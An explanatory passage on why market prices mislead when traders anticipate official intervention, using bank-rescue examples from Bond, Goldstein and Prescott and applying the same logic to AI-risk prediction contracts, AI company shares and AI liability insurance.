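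A deeper problem arises when traders know about the rule. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott analyzed this problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). Suppose officials want to rescue any bank whose shares would be worth less than $6 without help, and a rescue adds $3 to the value of each share. Investors know how healthy each bank is and correctly predict what officials will do.

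| Share value without help | Do officials want to rescue the bank? | Share price if investors expect that decision |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | Yes | $7 |
| $5 | Yes | $8 |
| $7 | No | $7 |
| $8 | No | $8 |

An official who sees a price of $7 cannot tell whether the bank needs help. If officials never rescued a bank at that price, shares in the weaker bank would fall to $4. Officials would then see that it was weak and rescue it, so investors should have paid $7 after all. If officials rely only on prices and always make the right decision, no price for the weaker bank is consistent with what they will do.

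Bond and his coauthors found that prices remain useful if officials also have their own information. Suppose an examiner estimates that a bank's shares would be worth $6 without help, give or take $1. The true value could be $5 or $7, so she can't tell whether the bank needs a rescue. But if the shares trade at $8, the table shows that their value without help must be either $5 or $8. Her estimate rules out $8, so the value is $5 and the bank needs a rescue.

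In Hart and Zingales's plan, a bank issues only as many shares as it needs to bring the insurance price down, so the size of the response can vary. This makes the problem less severe, because the price could settle near the trigger. But officials would then learn little from the price about how weak the bank would be without new capital.

The same logic applies to some possible markets in AI risk. A contract might pay $100 if AI causes a major but survivable disaster next year. Suppose the chance is 20% if the government does nothing, but traders expect it to step in and reduce the chance to 2%. Ignoring interest and any premium for risk, the contract's price is $2. The price would be the same if the chance were 2% without any government action. If officials took the low price as a reason not to act, the chance of disaster would be 20%.

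An exchange could try to make the price reflect only the danger without intervention by refunding everyone if the government acts. But officials are most likely to hold back when their confidential information is reassuring. Traders would take that into account, so the price would understate what might happen if officials held back for some other reason.

AI companies' shares have the same problem in reverse, because intervention would probably lower their value. Suppose a company is worth $10 a share at its normal pace of research and $14 if the pace doubles, but investors expect the government to respond to a doubling with restrictions that cost the company $4 a share. The shares would trade at $10 at either pace.

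The feedback disappears if the government's actions cannot affect the payout. For example, a contract could pay if an auditor finds that a company's research sped up by half or more last quarter. Halting a training run next month cannot change what happened last quarter, so officials could act on the price without distorting it. As in existing prediction markets, though, traders would be limited by the evidence available to them.

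Expected government action would lower the premium for insurance against harm caused by AI, but insurers could inspect a company before covering it, which would give them information that ordinary traders lack. Because insurers cap what they will pay, the premium would reflect how likely a disaster is but not how far losses could exceed the cap. An insurer that covers losses up to $1 billion has no reason to charge more for a disaster that might cost $1 trillion than for an equally likely one that would cost $1 billion.
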